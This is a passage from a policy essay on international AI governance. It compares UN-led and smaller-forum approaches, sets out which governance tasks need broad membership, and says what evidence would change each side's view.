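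**Forum shopping** means taking an issue to whichever forum is most likely to give the result you want. It can hurt weaker countries, as when rich states moved negotiations on intellectual property from one UN body to another and then into the trade system, despite protests from developing countries. It can also help when negotiations stall. Campaigners against landmines gave up on slow UN talks and obtained a treaty through a separate process in Ottawa. With AI, the United States has backed the Delhi summit and rejected the UN panel, while China supports the UN but is also building its own organisation in Shanghai.

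It is harder to say which arrangement companies could manipulate more easily. A single body would give lobbyists one target, but with many forums the advantage goes to whoever can afford to send people to all of them, which is much easier for large AI companies than for a charity or a small government.

Cihon and colleagues conclude that a badly designed central body could be worse than fragmentation, and recommend watching the existing forums before creating one. They would check whether the forums' rules conflict, whether the forums cooperate, and whether they fill gaps without being told to. This is sensible advice, but they don't say how long to watch. Three years after the G7 asked companies to share information about incidents, no forum reliably warns every affected country.

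### Which tasks need every country?

The choice between the UN and smaller groups is easier to make one task at a time. Ho and colleagues identified eight tasks that international institutions might perform. The table combines their remarks about membership with what each task seems to require in practice.

| Task | Whose participation matters most | Does it need nearly every country? |
|---|---|---|
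| Build agreement on AI's risks and benefits | Scientists from every region | Yes |
| Give more people access to advanced AI | Countries that lack it, and the developers | Yes |
| Help governments apply safety standards | Countries with few experts | Yes |
| Set safety standards | Countries that host leading developers | Not at first, but eventually |
| Check compliance | Countries with leading developers and large data centres | Not at first |
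| Research how to make AI safer | Developers, and governments they trust with their models | No |
| Build advanced AI jointly | Countries and companies that can pay for it | No |
| Control chips and other inputs | Countries that make them | No |

The UN is well suited to the first three tasks. A report on AI's risks will carry more weight in Ethiopia if Ethiopians helped to write it, and a training programme can't help a country it excludes. But Ho and colleagues warn that even for these tasks, broad representation may make scientific agreement harder to reach. They prefer wide geographic representation in the body that makes decisions and mostly scientists in the groups that do the research.

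Safety research, by contrast, is harder to open to many participants, because researchers need close access to unreleased models and each additional person might leak or copy one. Because people around the world see AI's risks differently, Ho and colleagues expected governments already concerned about those risks, such as those of the United States and Britain, to begin this work with developers and civil society groups. They wanted membership to broaden eventually so that people elsewhere would trust and use the results.

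Neither the G7 nor the UN is well suited to checking compliance. Inspectors would need access to laboratories and data centres in the United States and China, but the G7 excludes China, and the UN can't force either government to admit them. Ho and colleagues thought that monitoring might be feasible because advanced AI depends on large amounts of computing power, which is hard to hide. Roberts and colleagues are more sceptical, because AI does not depend on a scarce material as nuclear weapons do. Both points could be true at different times. Training a frontier model now requires an enormous data centre, but if costs fall, many more people will be able to build something dangerous, and a group of two or three governments would no longer be enough to monitor them.

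The 2023 paper had eleven authors, of whom three worked at Google DeepMind and one at OpenAI, companies that such institutions might one day inspect. This doesn't invalidate the paper's list of tasks, which includes audits and licensing, but it is a reason not to treat the paper as neutral on who should take part.

### What would change each side's mind?

The case for UN leadership would be somewhat weaker if there were no draft of Guterres's framework by November 2027, or if the second UN Global Dialogue produced only another summary. It would suffer more if most countries supported a text but the United States and China ignored it, because including everyone would not have brought in the governments that matter most for frontier AI. The case for UN leadership on incident warnings would also be weaker if a smaller forum began to warn non-members quickly and reliably.

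The next year will test whether a small group can keep working when its chair is unenthusiastic. Supporters of the G7 should reconsider if the Hiroshima process stalls under the American chairmanship, or if developing countries adopt standards written in Shanghai that conflict with the G7's. But if many countries outside the G7 wrote its code into their own laws without pressure, that would be strong evidence that outsiders care more about whether rules are useful than about who wrote them.

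People who favour many forums need evidence that the forums can correct their own failures. One useful sign would be an incident report that a company could file once and that the EU, the G7 and the UN would all accept. If companies had to obey contradictory rules, or if several more incidents crossed borders without anyone warning the countries affected, a central body would look better despite its risks.

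The American administration would probably respond most to evidence about China. If Chinese developers accepted inspections that American experts could verify, an agreement would slow both sides rather than just one. A serious attack on the United States using a foreign model might also persuade the administration that national law was not enough. The administration could also strengthen its own case. If the auditors under the White House Accord publish detailed findings and companies fix the problems, other governments will have less reason to want a UN body to do the auditing.
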